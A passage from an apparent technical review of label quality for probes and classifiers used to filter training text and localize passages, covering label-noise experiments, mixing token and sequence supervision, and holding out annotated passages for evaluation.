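Rathi and Radford flipped token labels at random before filtering to measure the effect of label errors. Their best classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and further increases had a smaller effect. They could partly compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text, but this somewhat reduced the model's other abilities.

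Systematic errors in the training labels were less harmful. Rathi and Radford used a probe on a very small model to label new text, then trained a probe on a larger model with those labels. The second probe was more accurate than the first at the token level but less accurate at the document level.

A few token labels could also supplement many sequence-level ones, for example by adding a token loss on the annotated passages to the passage loss on all passages. Bujel and colleagues suggested combining their attention method with token supervision but did not test this. Obeso and colleagues came close to such a mixture for their two main models, combining 8,000 annotated long answers per model with 1,000 or 2,000 trivia answers. Each trivia answer had one label, right or wrong, which they attached to the words that gave the answer. The combination worked best overall, although long answers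 alone also worked well.

A researcher with only a few dozen marked passages may learn more by keeping them for testing than by training on them. Using them to choose a pooling rule, a temperature or a threshold also counts as training, so the final localization score has to come from other marked passages.
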